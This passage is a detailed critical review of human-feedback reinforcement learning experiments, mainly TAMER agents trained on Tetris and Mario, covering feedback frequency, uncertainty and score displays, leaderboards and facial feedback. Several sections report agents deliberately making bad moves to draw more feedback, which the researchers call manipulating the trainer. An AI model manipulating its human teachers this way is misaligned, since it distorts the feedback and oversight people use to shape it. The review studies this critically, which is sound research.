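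Two details suggest that something like this happened. First, feedback was generally more frequent in all three groups after Knox and colleagues removed the unsuccessful teachers, so those teachers had tended to give less of it, and the rise was larger in the reactive and yoked groups. Second, the filter kept 16 of the 19 greedy teachers but only a third of the others. Removing the others in pairs exaggerates that contrast. If partners succeeded independently, a third of the pairs would survive when about 58% of individuals had succeeded, and the earlier exclusions may have removed some pairs too. Even so, the second analysis included nearly all of the greedy group but not nearly all of the reactive group.

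Knox and colleagues had already excluded nine people who barely responded and six who stopped before 800 steps, along with the partners of those in the matched groups. Of these fifteen, two were greedy teachers, four reactive and nine yoked. An agent that plays badly for no reason its teacher can see may put people off teaching, although fifteen people are too few to be sure. It is unclear whether the group sizes of 19, 30 and 30 include the excluded people.

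A cleaner design would have everyone first train a greedy agent until it played reasonably well, then assign the successful teachers to the three groups. That way, the agent's misbehaviour could not affect who was in the analysis.

Later summaries have dropped the qualification. Li and colleagues, with Knox as a co-author, wrote in 2013 that the manipulative agents got more frequent feedback overall but performed worse. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* gives much the same account. But the higher frequency comes from an analysis of the successful teachers, whose agents performed about equally well, and the worse performance comes from an analysis of all the teachers, whose feedback frequencies did not differ significantly.

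### Why the misbehaving agents learned less

Since the groups gave feedback about equally often, the greedy agents must have learned more from each signal. Knox and colleagues offer two explanations.

The examples themselves may have been less useful. To play well, an agent has to tell the best placement from the second-best, and greedy play produces feedback on those placements. Misbehaviour produces feedback on mediocre and terrible ones, which the agent would never choose in an offline test. TAMER's update rule makes this worse, because if the agent deliberately makes a move for which it predicts strong disapproval, and the teacher strongly disapproves, there is almost no error to learn from.

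Bad examples can also do harm, because a linear model has to compromise by fitting good and bad placements with the same weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher gives −1 for each row a placement adds to the stack and −3 for a placement that creates one hole. The teacher then prefers adding two rows (−2) to creating a hole (−3). If the agent deliberately creates four holes at once, the teacher can give only −4, the lowest score the keys allow, which is −1 per hole. If enough examples like this move the model's weight for a hole from −3 to −1.5, the agent will choose the hole over the two rows. The real model was more flexible, but Knox and colleagues suspect that it made the same kind of compromise.

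The other explanation is that the teachers' judgments got worse, perhaps out of frustration. A teacher who punishes a hole and then sees the agent make another cannot tell whether the agent failed to learn or picked a bad move at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a version of COACH that avoids this problem by taking the most probable action, although the theory behind its update rule calls for choosing actions at random according to the policy. The researchers made this change because a mixed sequence of actions is hard to judge accurately, and because they expected teachers to become frustrated if they could not see their feedback having an effect. They gave these as reasons for the design and did not measure them.

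If judgments did get worse, even a small decline may have been enough to hurt the agent's learning. In simulations from *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), a learner whose advice was right 95% of the time did about as well as one that always got correct advice. At 80%, it did about as well as a learner with no adviser. Those teachers were programs that told the learner what to do, so the exact percentages would not carry over to people judging Tetris moves.

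Knox and colleagues describe a test that would separate the two explanations. Researchers would take the moves that each group's agents had received feedback on, replace the human feedback with scores from one fixed rule, and train new agents on the result. If the agents trained on the reactive group's moves still played worse, the moves would explain the gap, and if the gap closed, the teachers' judgments would explain it. The 2012 article does not include this analysis.

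The useless-examples explanation seems more likely, because it follows from how TAMER learns and doesn't require any change in the teachers. But the divided results complicate it. Most agents either played well or hardly played, so a group's average depends mainly on how many of its agents learned to play. Early in training, the agent's ranking of moves means little, so its "bad" moves are not reliably bad, and the argument about telling the best placements apart hardly applies. At that stage, the teacher needs to see feedback change the agent's play, and random choices hide that.

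### Manipulating the teacher

Reinforcement learning researchers usually sort an agent's actions into exploitation, where it takes the action it currently rates best, and exploration, where it tries another one to learn more about it. Knox and colleagues argue that the reactive agent's bad moves fit neither category, because their purpose was to change the teacher's behaviour. The distinction holds whether or not the moves succeeded. Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*, describes both experiments as manipulations of the trainer.

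Knox and colleagues also compare the experiment with classroom studies, which found that children who misbehave often get more attention from teachers. Those studies are correlational, and researchers can't randomly assign children to misbehave. Knox and colleagues say their experiment established the first causal connection between misbehaviour and teacher attention. That claim is too strong, because it rests on a result with p < 0.1 in a subset chosen based on results.

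Knox and colleagues consider three descriptions of what the agent did. The most cautious is manipulation. It could also be communication, although they do not assume that the teachers understood any message. More speculatively, the agent punishes the teacher for not paying attention, which makes more sense if people care how their agent does, as some participants' comments suggested. They also cite an earlier robot, by Nicolescu and Matarić, that repeated a failed action to show that it needed help. That robot was stuck, whereas the Tetris agent could have made a better move, so a teacher who took its bad moves as a sign of difficulty would be wrong.

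Knox and colleagues call it ethically questionable to deceive teachers for the sake of performance. They point out that their critique experiment gives no reason to do so, since the agents turned out just as good when people knew they were teaching. The experiment itself had to deceive 30 people to test this. They are less firm about misbehaviour, writing that an agent able to manipulate its teacher should not necessarily do so, and that designers should consider when more training is worth the human effort.

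In this experiment, the agent's misbehaviour was not worth it, because across all the teachers it produced worse agents for about the same amount of feedback. It would be harder to judge a method that did improve the agent by playing on the teacher's concern for it. Teachers stop giving feedback for good reasons as well as bad ones, and a satisfied teacher who sees the agent suddenly fail may blame their own teaching. On a physical robot, deliberate mistakes could also break things.

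Knox and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated agent could measure its own confidence and ask the teacher for help only when it is unsure what to do. The teacher would then spend time on decisions where the agent needs help, without being misled.

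## Tetris over a week, with the agent's uncertainty or score on display

A program can show teachers how an agent is doing without making it play badly on purpose. In the week-long Tetris study, Li and colleagues put a small bar graph above the board that showed some teachers how uncertain the agent was and others how many lines it had cleared. People who saw either graph trained for longer and gave more feedback than people with the plain interface. Those who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, but their agents finished with the lowest average score. The 2013 conference paper reports the experiment, and the 2015 journal article adds a simulation to explain the low scores.

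### Fifty-one teachers at home

Li and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 from more than ten countries by email, a Facebook page, flyers and posters. Some had a background in AI, and at least eight could not program. They trained their agents in a web browser and could come back as often as they liked for seven days. They pressed one key to reward the last placement and another to punish it, and the screen flashed blue or red to confirm the signal.

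The researchers randomly and evenly assigned people to the plain interface (the control group), the uncertainty display or the score display. All three groups trained the same kind of agent that Knox and colleagues used as their control in 2012. The graphs were not an input to the learning algorithm, so they could affect learning only by changing what the teacher did.

They then dropped 19 people, leaving 16 in the control group, 19 with the uncertainty display and 16 with the score display. Some of those dropped had registered but never started. Others had come back under the wrong ID and so trained more than one agent, which means the exclusions removed some of the keener teachers. If the original 70 people were split evenly, the uncertainty group lost four or five and the other groups lost seven or eight each. Li and colleagues do not report how many people they dropped for each reason.

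### What the uncertainty bar measured

The program treated the agent as more certain on a board if the teacher had already given feedback on similar boards. To compare two boards, it took the difference between them on each feature, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. This gives a single distance. It then found the three nearest boards that had received feedback and combined their distances:

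U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest of these boards, d₂ to the second and d₃ to the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distances are 40, 60 and 100:

1. Before the teacher responds, the uncertainty is 0.55 × 40 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 100 = 55.
2. The teacher presses a key. The current board now counts as one that has received feedback, and its distance from itself is 0.
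3. The three nearest distances become 0, 40 and 60, so the uncertainty falls to 0.30 × 40 + 0.15 × 60 = 21.

The result is the same whichever key the teacher presses, because the formula does not include the sign of the feedback. A teacher who praises a terrible placement lowers the bar exactly as much as one who punishes it. On a board that has not had feedback before, a key press always cuts the score by at least 55%. (The smallest cut comes when the three old distances are equal, because the score then falls from d to 0.45 × d.)

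The formula doesn't include the placement either. Its features describe only the stack, so the score would be the same wherever the agent was about to put the piece. Li and colleagues present the score as a coarse measure of uncertainty about the agent's current action, but "data coverage", their term in the 2015 abstract, fits better. Sophie's gaze, by contrast, reflected how nearly tied the agent's options were.

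The squared features probably also made the bar sensitive to tall stacks. Columns of height 1 and 2 differ by 3 on the squared feature (4 − 1), while columns of height 10 and 11 differ by 21 (121 − 100). If all 46 features entered the distance, as the definition implies, two tall stacks could be far apart by this measure even when a player would treat them alike.

The researchers chose this measure because they expected it to bring in the most feedback. They also assumed that teachers could both reduce uncertainty and improve learning by giving as much feedback on as many boards as possible.

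The graph showed a pink bar for the current board. After the piece landed, the bar turned dark blue and, if the teacher had responded, shrank to the new value. The vertical axis was labelled only "high" and "low". Each key press therefore had an immediate visible effect, whereas the plain interface showed only the coloured flash.

### What the score bar measured

The score display had one bar for each game, and the bar's height was the number of lines the agent had cleared. The current game's bar was pink and grew as the agent played, and the bars for earlier games stayed in dark blue. Li and colleagues made the two graphs look alike so that the groups would differ only in what their graph measured.

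The two displays still differed in how fast they responded. A key press moved the uncertainty bar within one piece, but a teacher could not judge a new score until the game ended. A row has ten squares and a piece fills four, so an agent needs about 2.5 pieces for every line. At 1,000 lines per game, roughly what the trained agents reached, a game lasts about 2,500 pieces. The long wait to see whether the agent would beat its last score could alone have kept people watching.

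### Longer training or more feedback

The table gives each group's average as a multiple of the control group's. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| Compared with the control group (= 1) | Score display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of training | 2.2 (p < 0.02) | 1.3 (p = 0.05) |
| Time steps | 5.7 (p < 0.01) | 2.7 (p = 0.076) |
| Feedback signals | 1.7 (p = 0.03) | 3.9 (p < 0.02) |
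| Signals per time step | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Signals per minute | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Time steps per minute | 2.6 | 2.1 |

People who saw the agent's score gave more signals in total than the control group because they taught for longer, but they gave only about 0.3 times as many per step. People who saw its uncertainty gave about 1.4 times as many signals per step as the control group. They also stayed for more steps, though not significantly more. The last row suggests that both groups ran the game at more than twice the control group's speed, which would explain why they exceeded the control group by much more in time steps than in minutes.

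The exact multiples are ambiguous. In the 2013 paper, Li and colleagues write that the score display produced "565%" more time steps, which literally means 6.65 times as many, while the 2015 article gives the figure as 5.7 times as many. If the literal reading is right, every multiple in the first three rows should be one higher. Signals per step would then be 0.4 and 1.3, and the pattern would not change.

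All the tests were one-tailed, like Thomaz's. When the p-values are doubled to make them two-tailed, those for the score display's increases in minutes and time steps stay below 0.05, as does the one for the uncertainty display's increase in signals. The p-value for the score display's increase in signals rises to about 0.07, and the one for the uncertainty display's increase in minutes rises to 0.10. The score display's most reliable effect was therefore to lengthen the training, while the uncertainty display's was to raise the number of signals.

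A few very persistent people may account for much of the extra training with the score display. The longest training lasted about 20,000 steps, and one teacher who trained that long would add 1,250 steps to the average of a group of 16. The test for the score display's extra steps has 16 degrees of freedom, whereas two groups of 16 with similar spread would give 30, which implies that training length varied several times more with the score display than without it. Li and colleagues report averages but no medians, so the typical teacher who saw the score may have taught for much less than 5.7 times as long as the typical control teacher.

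### High at first, low later

Li and colleagues also plotted the number of feedback signals in each block of 200 steps. All three groups gave the most feedback early, but feedback fell much more slowly in the group with the uncertainty display. After 6,000 steps, that group was still giving more feedback than the other two.

All the control teachers had stopped by step 2,800. Until then, their curve may combine teachers dropping out with the remaining teachers giving feedback less often, because the researchers do not say whether each point averages over everyone or only over the people still teaching. They also do not show individual teachers' curves.

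The totals help to distinguish dropout from a fall in feedback per step, because they include only steps that somebody taught. For every 100 steps and 100 signals in the control group, the score-display group had about 570 steps and 170 signals. If the score-display group gave 100 signals over its first 100 steps, as the control group did, it gave only 70 over the other 470, which is about 15% of the control group's rate. Dropout cannot explain that lower rate, since people who have left add no steps, so the teachers who remained must have been giving less feedback per step.

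The score display may not have made anyone less attentive. If everybody gives less feedback as training goes on, people who stay longer add many late steps with little feedback, which lowers their average feedback per step even if they started out giving as much as the control group.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for the uncertainty display. After the first 100 steps and 100 signals, the teachers gave 290 more signals over 170 more steps, about 1.7 times the control group's rate. Staying longer cannot explain this higher rate, so the teachers must have responded to more pieces or pressed the keys more often for each piece.

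A later paper, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, summarizes earlier research as showing that people who train TAMER agents typically give plenty of feedback at the start and very little afterwards. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say people also tend to give less positive feedback over time, and count this as a loss of quality. By MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage formula, praise should shrink as the learner improves, so fading praise can also be a sign of good teaching. The curves from the week-long study do not separate approvals from disapprovals, so they cannot show which kind of feedback declined.

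The timing of the drop in feedback fits more than one cause. In all three groups, the agents' offline performance improved for roughly the first 600 steps and then stagnated. Teachers could have slowed down at about that point because they were satisfied, had given up hope of further progress, or were bored.

The uncertainty group's results are evidence against the explanation that people give less feedback because they are too tired to continue. These teachers trained for more steps than the control group and still gave more feedback per step. They could evidently keep pressing the keys when they had a reason to, although they may have been responding to the uncertainty bar rather than to the agent.

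The agents had stopped improving by about step 600, so much of the extra feedback probably came too late to help, especially from the score-display group, which taught for the most steps.

### Final scores

At the end of training, the researchers tested each agent offline. The last column below gives an estimated range of true differences compatible with the data (a 95% interval), calculated from the p-values.

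| Group | Lines per game | Difference from control | p | Range of plausible differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 926.5 | | | |
| Score display | 1,241.8 | +315 | 0.27 | about −700 to +1,300 |
| Uncertainty display | 645.1 | −281 | 0.24 | about −1,100 to +500 |

Neither difference is significant. The uncertainty display may have made agents much worse, left them unchanged or made them somewhat better. These p-values come from one-tailed tests, so the two-tailed versions would be about 0.5. Li and colleagues had predicted that both displays would improve performance, so a one-tailed test is especially hard to justify for a difference in the opposite direction.

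Li and colleagues write in both abstracts that performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information", but they acknowledge in both results sections and the 2013 conclusion that the differences are not significant. They leave this out of the 2015 conclusion.

The reported t values do not match the p-values. For the score display, the 2015 article gives t(30) = 1.70 and p = 0.27, but that t value corresponds to a one-tailed p of 0.05. All the printed t values are the cut-offs for significance at 5%, so only the p-values are informative.

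Li and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, and it certainly was. The p-values imply that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 1,400 lines, more than the average score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 315 lines, an experiment would need roughly 300 teachers in each group.

They also point out that the score-display agents consistently did best throughout training and the uncertainty-display agents worst. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because successive tests measured the same agents 200 steps apart. A group that began with a few lucky agents would stay ahead on every later test. After a teacher stopped, the agent's last score also counted again in every later test.

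Even so, teachers who saw the agent's uncertainty gave almost four times as much feedback, and there is no sign that their agents benefited. Whether or not the display did harm, this contradicts the expectation that more feedback produces a better agent.

### Where the feedback went

Li and colleagues suspected that the uncertainty display had distracted teachers, leading them to give feedback to shrink the bar rather than to improve the agent. They first looked at which boards received feedback, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points described by many numbers differ most.

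For Tetris boards, the first direction accounted for 45% of the variation and mostly reflected the height of the stack and the number of holes. The second accounted for 9.5% and reflected the shape of the stack, from n-shaped (tallest in the middle) to u-shaped (tallest at the sides).

After step 600, people with the score display gave most of their feedback on boards near the centre of the second direction, where the stack is fairly level. People with the uncertainty display gave feedback on a much wider range of shapes, including many n-shaped stacks. The groups had begun to diverge after about step 300, while the agents were still improving. Within the uncertainty group, teachers with more focused feedback had better agents.

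This is suggestive but has several problems:

- **More signals cover more ground.** The uncertainty group gave more than twice as many signals as the score-display group. The researchers plotted each board with feedback as a coloured dot, and a plot with more dots will look more spread out even if the teachers' habits are the same. They reported no test of the difference in spread.
- **The agent's play affects which boards its teacher sees.** An agent that plays well keeps its stack level, so its teacher has fewer odd shapes to respond to. Focused feedback could therefore be a result of having a good agent.
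- **The control group does not fit well.** In the introduction to the 2013 paper, Li and colleagues describe feedback as concentrated only in the score-display group and much less selective in the other two. Yet the control agents scored higher on average than those in the uncertainty group.

The researchers had also expected feedback on as many boards as possible to help learning, and they treated a wide spread as a sign of poor feedback only after seeing the scores. They could still be right, because feedback on strange stacks could distort a linear model, much as Knox and colleagues suspect that their agents' deliberately bad moves did.

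### Simulating a distracted teacher

In the 2015 article, Li and colleagues tested the distraction idea with a simulated teacher. It gives the appropriate signal when it judges a placement good or bad. When it has no opinion, it gives random feedback with probability ε and otherwise stays silent. A teacher who presses a key just to shrink the bar should behave this way.

The researchers took the recorded training of the 16 control teachers and added random signals to the steps where those teachers had given no feedback. They tried values of ε between 0.1 and 0.5, repeated the process ten times for each teacher and trained a new TAMER agent on each altered record.

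If a teacher responds to 30 of 100 pieces, then with ε = 0.25 the simulation adds 17 or 18 random signals for the other 70, so more than a third of all the signals are noise.

Random signals add noise and also pull TAMER's predictions towards 0. Suppose the agent predicts feedback of 0.8 for a placement on which the teacher was silent. A random approval (+1) gives an error of 0.2, and a random disapproval (−1) gives an error of −1.8. The average error is −0.8, so on average the model lowers a well-founded prediction that silence would have left unchanged.

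Average uncertainty and final performance generally fell as ε rose. With ε = 0.25, both were very close to the real uncertainty group's. Li and colleagues conclude that the teachers in that group behaved like people who replace a quarter of their neutral judgements with random feedback.

The match is worse over time. For the first 400 steps, ε = 0.25 fits the real group's uncertainty best. After that, the real uncertainty is much lower than in the simulation, and ε = 0.5 fits better. But an ε of 0.5 throughout is too high for the early steps and matches the final performance poorly. Li and colleagues infer that the teachers became more distracted once the agents had stopped improving. That would make sense, since a teacher with little left to correct still had a bar that responded to every key press. Li and colleagues did not report a simulation in which ε rose during training.

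Extra feedback can plausibly do harm. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* found that, with simulated advisers, giving more advice slightly lowered the learner's reward when a quarter of the advice was wrong.

The simulation is weak evidence that real teachers' extra feedback was random. Any extra feedback lowers the uncertainty score, whether random or considered, so matching the group's uncertainty only shows roughly how many more steps received feedback. The only evidence that the extra signals were random is that the simulation also matched the group's performance, and the performance gap it explains may be due to chance.

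The simulation also counts every silence as a neutral judgement, although the teacher may have been satisfied or looking elsewhere. The altered records keep the original sequence of boards, whereas a real agent given random feedback would have played differently and faced other boards. That might have made things worse or given the teacher a chance to correct them.

A fairer test would add the same number of sensible signals to the control records, for example from a strong Tetris program, and see whether performance rose. If it did, the uncertainty group's extra feedback must have been worse than the added signals. Researchers could also use such a program to grade both groups' signals and compare their error rates. Li and colleagues report neither analysis.

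### Empathetic teachers with worse agents

After the training, 38 people answered a questionnaire that included items on empathy and competitiveness. Li and colleagues had expected empathetic people to spend more time with the uncertainty display and train better agents, and competitive people to do the same with the score display.

With the uncertainty display, by contrast, more empathetic teachers had worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). The correlation accounts for about half of the variation in performance. This fits the distraction explanation if empathetic people saw a high uncertainty bar as a sign of distress and tried to relieve it.

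The distraction account also predicts that these people would press the keys more often, but empathy in this group did not correlate significantly with the number of signals (r = 0.23) or the number of steps with feedback (r = 0.07). The empathetic teachers must have given worse feedback without giving much more of it.

The groups were small. The reported correlations and p-values are consistent with 13 respondents with the uncertainty display, 14 with the score display and 11 in the control group, 38 in total. Li and colleagues calculated 24 correlations, of which about one would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance. Correcting for 24 tests would require a p-value of about 0.002, and the result narrowly misses that threshold.

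With the score display, more empathetic teachers gave more signals (r = 0.60, p = 0.024) and gave them on more steps (r = 0.63, p = 0.016), but their agents were no better (r = 0.05). Competitiveness did not correlate significantly with anything in any group.

### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues sum up their results with a management saying, "you get what you measure", meaning that people tend to improve the number their manager tracks and neglect everything else. Here, measuring performance improved it, while measuring uncertainty reduced uncertainty at the expense of performance.

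Uncertainty fell in the group that could see it, but the formula for uncertainty makes this almost automatic when people give more feedback. The changes in performance are the interesting part of the claim, and neither was significant.

The saying also applies only if people worked towards the number on display. The score-display group might have kept watching to see how a long game ended, and the uncertainty group might have pressed keys because pressing them made something move. Thomaz gave a similar explanation for the rising feedback in Sophie's Kitchen, where people said they gave more once they thought it was helping. In Tetris, though, useless feedback moved the bar just as well.

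The experiment had no group that saw a meaningless graph, so it can't show whether the effects came from the information on display. A bar that shrank after every key press might have drawn as much feedback as the uncertainty bar, which would mean that only the immediate response mattered. Teachers might also have kept training just as long with a bar that showed the time since the last game ended instead of the score.

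People do not always try to improve the measure on display. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014), a later study with leaderboards, suggests that some teachers trained a more complex behaviour suited to a different way of scoring the game.

The result doesn't rule out showing teachers a learner's uncertainty. This measure fell after any feedback on an unfamiliar board, and a better one might fall only when the feedback helped the agent choose between placements. In 2013, Li and colleagues planned to develop other measures and to use uncertainty in the learning algorithm itself. In 2015, they advised that encouraging more feedback helps only if teachers don't feel forced to judge placements they have no strong opinion about.

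### Later experiments with the score display

The same research group used the score display again in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), a Tetris experiment with 85 people on Facebook. One group had the score display, another had the plain interface, and two more had leaderboards. The paper plots the results for the first two groups but gives no figures for the difference between them, and its discussion is about the leaderboard groups.

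Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, had 561 museum visitors train agents to play the video game Infinite Mario. That was enough people to test the score display properly, but the control group saw the agent's score too. Li and colleagues still cite the earlier work as showing that teachers who know how their agent is performing, over time and relative to others, give more feedback and train better agents. Neither experiment included the uncertainty display.

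## Leaderboards on Facebook and in a science museum

The score display in the week-long Tetris study let teachers compare an agent only with its own earlier games. In two later experiments, Li and colleagues added a leaderboard that also showed how each teacher's agent ranked against other people's. On Facebook, people with a leaderboard taught longer and gave more feedback. In an Amsterdam science museum, where nobody could teach for more than 15 minutes, the leaderboard did little to increase feedback.

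### Four groups on Facebook

In the Facebook experiment, 85 people trained Tetris agents through an app. Li and colleagues compared four versions of it:

- the plain interface (the control group);
- the display of the agent's own scores, game by game;
- the score display plus a leaderboard that ranked the agent against those of the teacher's Facebook friends and everyone else using the app;
- the leaderboard plus Facebook notifications, which reached people while they were not using the app and told them how their agent was doing compared with others.

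The reported correlations and p-values imply about 20 people in the leaderboard group and 25 in the notification group.

People in the two leaderboard groups taught for more time steps than people in the other two groups, and gave feedback on more steps. Li and colleagues call the results significant but do not say which pairs of groups differed. Their May 2014 summary shows training time and feedback as box plots, without averages. It does not include the share of steps that received feedback, so competition may have made people give feedback more often or only kept them teaching longer. Agents in the leaderboard groups also cleared more lines per game, but the summary includes no test of that difference.

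### Who responded to the notifications

Notifications raised the mean training time but lowered the median, compared with the leaderboard alone. In an invented example, five people with only the leaderboard teach for 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps. The median is 2,000 and the mean is 2,100. Five people with notifications teach for 200, 400, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The median falls to 1,000, but the mean rises to 5,320 because one person taught for 20,000 steps.

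So the typical teacher who got notifications taught for less time, while a few taught for much longer. The messages may have brought back people who already cared about their rank. They may also have discouraged people far down the list by interrupting them with news that their agent was losing. But with groups this small, one or two unusually persistent people could have landed in the notification group by chance. Checking whether people came back soon after a message would help show whether the messages made a difference.

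The number of notifications a person received had almost no relation to how many steps they taught (r = 0.18, p = 0.39), but was moderately correlated with the number of steps that received feedback (r = 0.41, p = 0.04). Neither correlation isolates the effect of the notifications, because Facebook sent them only to people who were away from the app, and someone who had given up could still receive them.

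### Checking the leaderboard

Li and colleagues estimated how often people looked at the leaderboard by counting how often they moved the mouse over its tabs. In both groups, more than half of the people did this at least once. People who did it more often also taught for more steps and had better agents.

| Correlation of mouse movements over the tabs with | Leaderboard | Leaderboard and notifications |
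|---|---|---|
| Time steps taught | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Agent's final offline performance | 0.72 | 0.67 |

These strong correlations don't show that checking the leaderboard made people work harder. Someone who teaches for ten times as long has ten times as many chances to move the mouse over the tabs, including by accident. Effort could also lead to checking, because a teacher whose agent is climbing the ranking has more reason to look at it. And a competitive person might both check more and teach more without either causing the other.

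The correlation of 0.89 calls for extra caution because a few extreme cases can dominate a correlation, and the notification group seems to have had some. Dividing the mouse movements by the number of steps would remove the effect of time. An even better test would be whether people who checked early went on to teach for longer than people who had taught just as much by then but had not checked.

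### Whether notifications improved the agents

In both papers from 2014, the notifications did not further improve the agents' performance. The October paper, *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback*, tentatively attributes this to the teachers who aimed at a different way of scoring Tetris. But *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), a later journal article on the same 85 people, reports that notifications improved the agents' learning.

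The most likely reason for the difference is that the results were scored differently. The 2014 summary counted cleared lines. The journal article adds an analysis using a score that "could be optimized from the trainer's perspective", and finds that notifications kept people training their agents towards policies that do well on that score.

In Tetris, the obvious candidate for such a score is the bonus for clearing several lines at once. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the original game gave one point per line, but later versions give extra points for clearing several lines together, and most of all for four, which takes a straight piece dropped into a deep well. Researchers mostly kept the original rule. If four lines at once earned 10 points and a single line earned 1, an agent that cleared 400 lines one at a time would get 400 points. An agent that cleared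 only 200 lines before its riskier stack reached the top, but cleared them in 50 sets of four, would get 500 points despite clearing half as many lines.

If people were teaching the agent to go for the big bonus, counting lines was an unfair measure of their teaching. But the new score came into the analysis after the line count had shown no gain, and a measure chosen at that stage can favour one group by luck. The gain also seems to have been small. In the copy of the abstract on the University of Oxford's website, Li and colleagues left the draft comment "though the effect is minor" straight after the claim of improved learning.

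### Fifteen minutes with Mario

The museum study was much larger. At NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 (209 adults and 352 children) taught TAMER agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. They came in groups of up to four, usually family or friends, and sat at separate tables in the same room, facing away from each other.

Mario earns 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin collected or monster killed. He loses 10 for dying and 0.01 for every time step, so running to the right is the quickest way to a good score. When the first author taught an agent on the easiest level, it reached 120 points in 12 attempts, while an ordinary reinforcement learning program had needed about 500 for a similar score.

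Everyone saw a graph of their own agent's scores. Some also saw a leaderboard with the first names, ranks and latest scores of the people they had come with. The comparison tests the effect of seeing companions' results as well as one's own. The researchers dropped 63 people, including one who quit after five minutes and others who had pressed the two keys in rapid alternation, so the remaining 498 were probably a little more attentive than museum visitors in general.

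In all four groups, feedback rose at first and then fell steeply. At the peak, agents received feedback on no more than about 60 of every 200 steps. The early rise resembles the one in Sophie's Kitchen and may have the same cause, since the visitors had no time to practise before they began.

The later fall in feedback is harder to attribute to satisfaction. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the agents' offline scores also rose quickly and then dropped, because teachers moved on to more complex behaviours. Some wanted Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earned no points, and to teach him this, they had to undo his habit of running to the right. These teachers still had much to correct, yet the average rate of feedback went down. Boredom or discouragement would explain that. Some of the silence may also have been deliberate, because teachers could press the space bar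 to freeze the agent's policy and watch it play. It is unclear whether the plotted steps include those taken while the policy was frozen.

### What competition added in the museum

Li and colleagues wrote about the museum results three times, and their account of competition changed.

| Account | Did a leaderboard bring more feedback? | Did it produce better agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | Yes (p = 0.05); among people also told to use their faces, p = 0.15 | Higher scores, not significant (p = 0.30 and 0.21) |
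| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Yes, before step 1,000 | Yes (p = 0.035), and most for the best teachers (p = 0.01) |
| *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020 | A trend before step 1,000, not significant | Yes, most for the agents that got furthest |

The extra feedback was slight. The effect sizes in the 2015 summary imply that the tests were one-tailed, so the two-tailed p-values would be about 0.10 and 0.30. The larger effect means that a randomly chosen visitor with a leaderboard gave more feedback than one without a leaderboard about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

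Leaderboards may have increased feedback more on Facebook because people there could teach for as long as they liked. Museum sessions ended after 15 minutes, so competition could add feedback only by making people respond more often, and it seems to have done that briefly if at all. If the 2,800 plotted steps cover the full 15 minutes, the first 1,000 took a little over five minutes.

The finding that competition improved the agents depends on how the researchers analysed the scores. In 2015, a simple comparison of the groups showed no significant difference. The later analysis also accounted for which of the game's three levels each agent usually reached in offline tests. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so the level reached explains most of the variation in scores, and removing that variation makes small differences between the groups easier to detect.

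But the level an agent reaches is a result of the teaching. The "best" teachers in this analysis are the people whose agents ended up on the top level, with or without a leaderboard. If competition changed who got there, the two groups of top teachers are different kinds of people, much like the successful teachers Knox and colleagues picked out after their Tetris experiment. To show that a leaderboard helps skilled teachers most, a study would have to measure their skill before the leaderboard appears. The reported tests also compare individuals, although members of a family shared a leaderboard and a room, so the sample had fewer than 498 independent cases.

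### Faces in place of key presses

Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent could learn from a smile or a frown, since people in the museum pressed the keys so rarely after the start. They filmed everyone and told about half the visitors that their facial expressions would train the agent along with their key presses. In fact only the key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time in a museum was too difficult.

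The researchers expected this instruction to distract people and produce worse agents, but it did not reduce the number of key presses. Agents scored slightly lower with it, though in 2015 the differences were not significant. The 2016 summary reports a significant negative effect among female teachers, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). This result comes from dividing the visitors by age and sex, and with many subgroups one could stand out by chance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

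The instruction made faces more expressive, mainly around the mouth, and competition made them more expressive still. The researchers then trained a neural network to tell approval from disapproval in two-second clips, each centred on a key press, and tested it on people whose clips were not used in training. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Group | Share of key presses that the network classified correctly |
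|---|---|
| Control | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use their faces | 78% |

The researchers tested whether the network's guesses were accurate enough to teach with by replaying the recorded training with those guesses in place of the real key presses. Agents in the first three groups did only a little better than agents trained on random signals. Agents in the group with the leaderboard and the instruction reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that always received the correct sign. Both scores are low in a game that awards 100 points for finishing one level.

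These results are little evidence of whether faces could replace missing key presses, because the network only saw faces at moments when somebody was pressing a key. It learned to tell which key the person had pressed, but never had to tell whether they had an opinion at all. If teachers who stop pressing keys also stop reacting with their faces, the camera would add nothing. The useful clips would come from the long stretches without key presses late in the session, where a program would have to distinguish a smile at Mario from a smile at a brother who has just lost.

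### Judging an agent after seeing a better one

A leaderboard may also change how people judge, but neither study tested this. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk for six experiments with Atari games. Each person watched two videos of agents playing and rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The first video showed a weak, middling or strong agent, and the second always showed a middling one.

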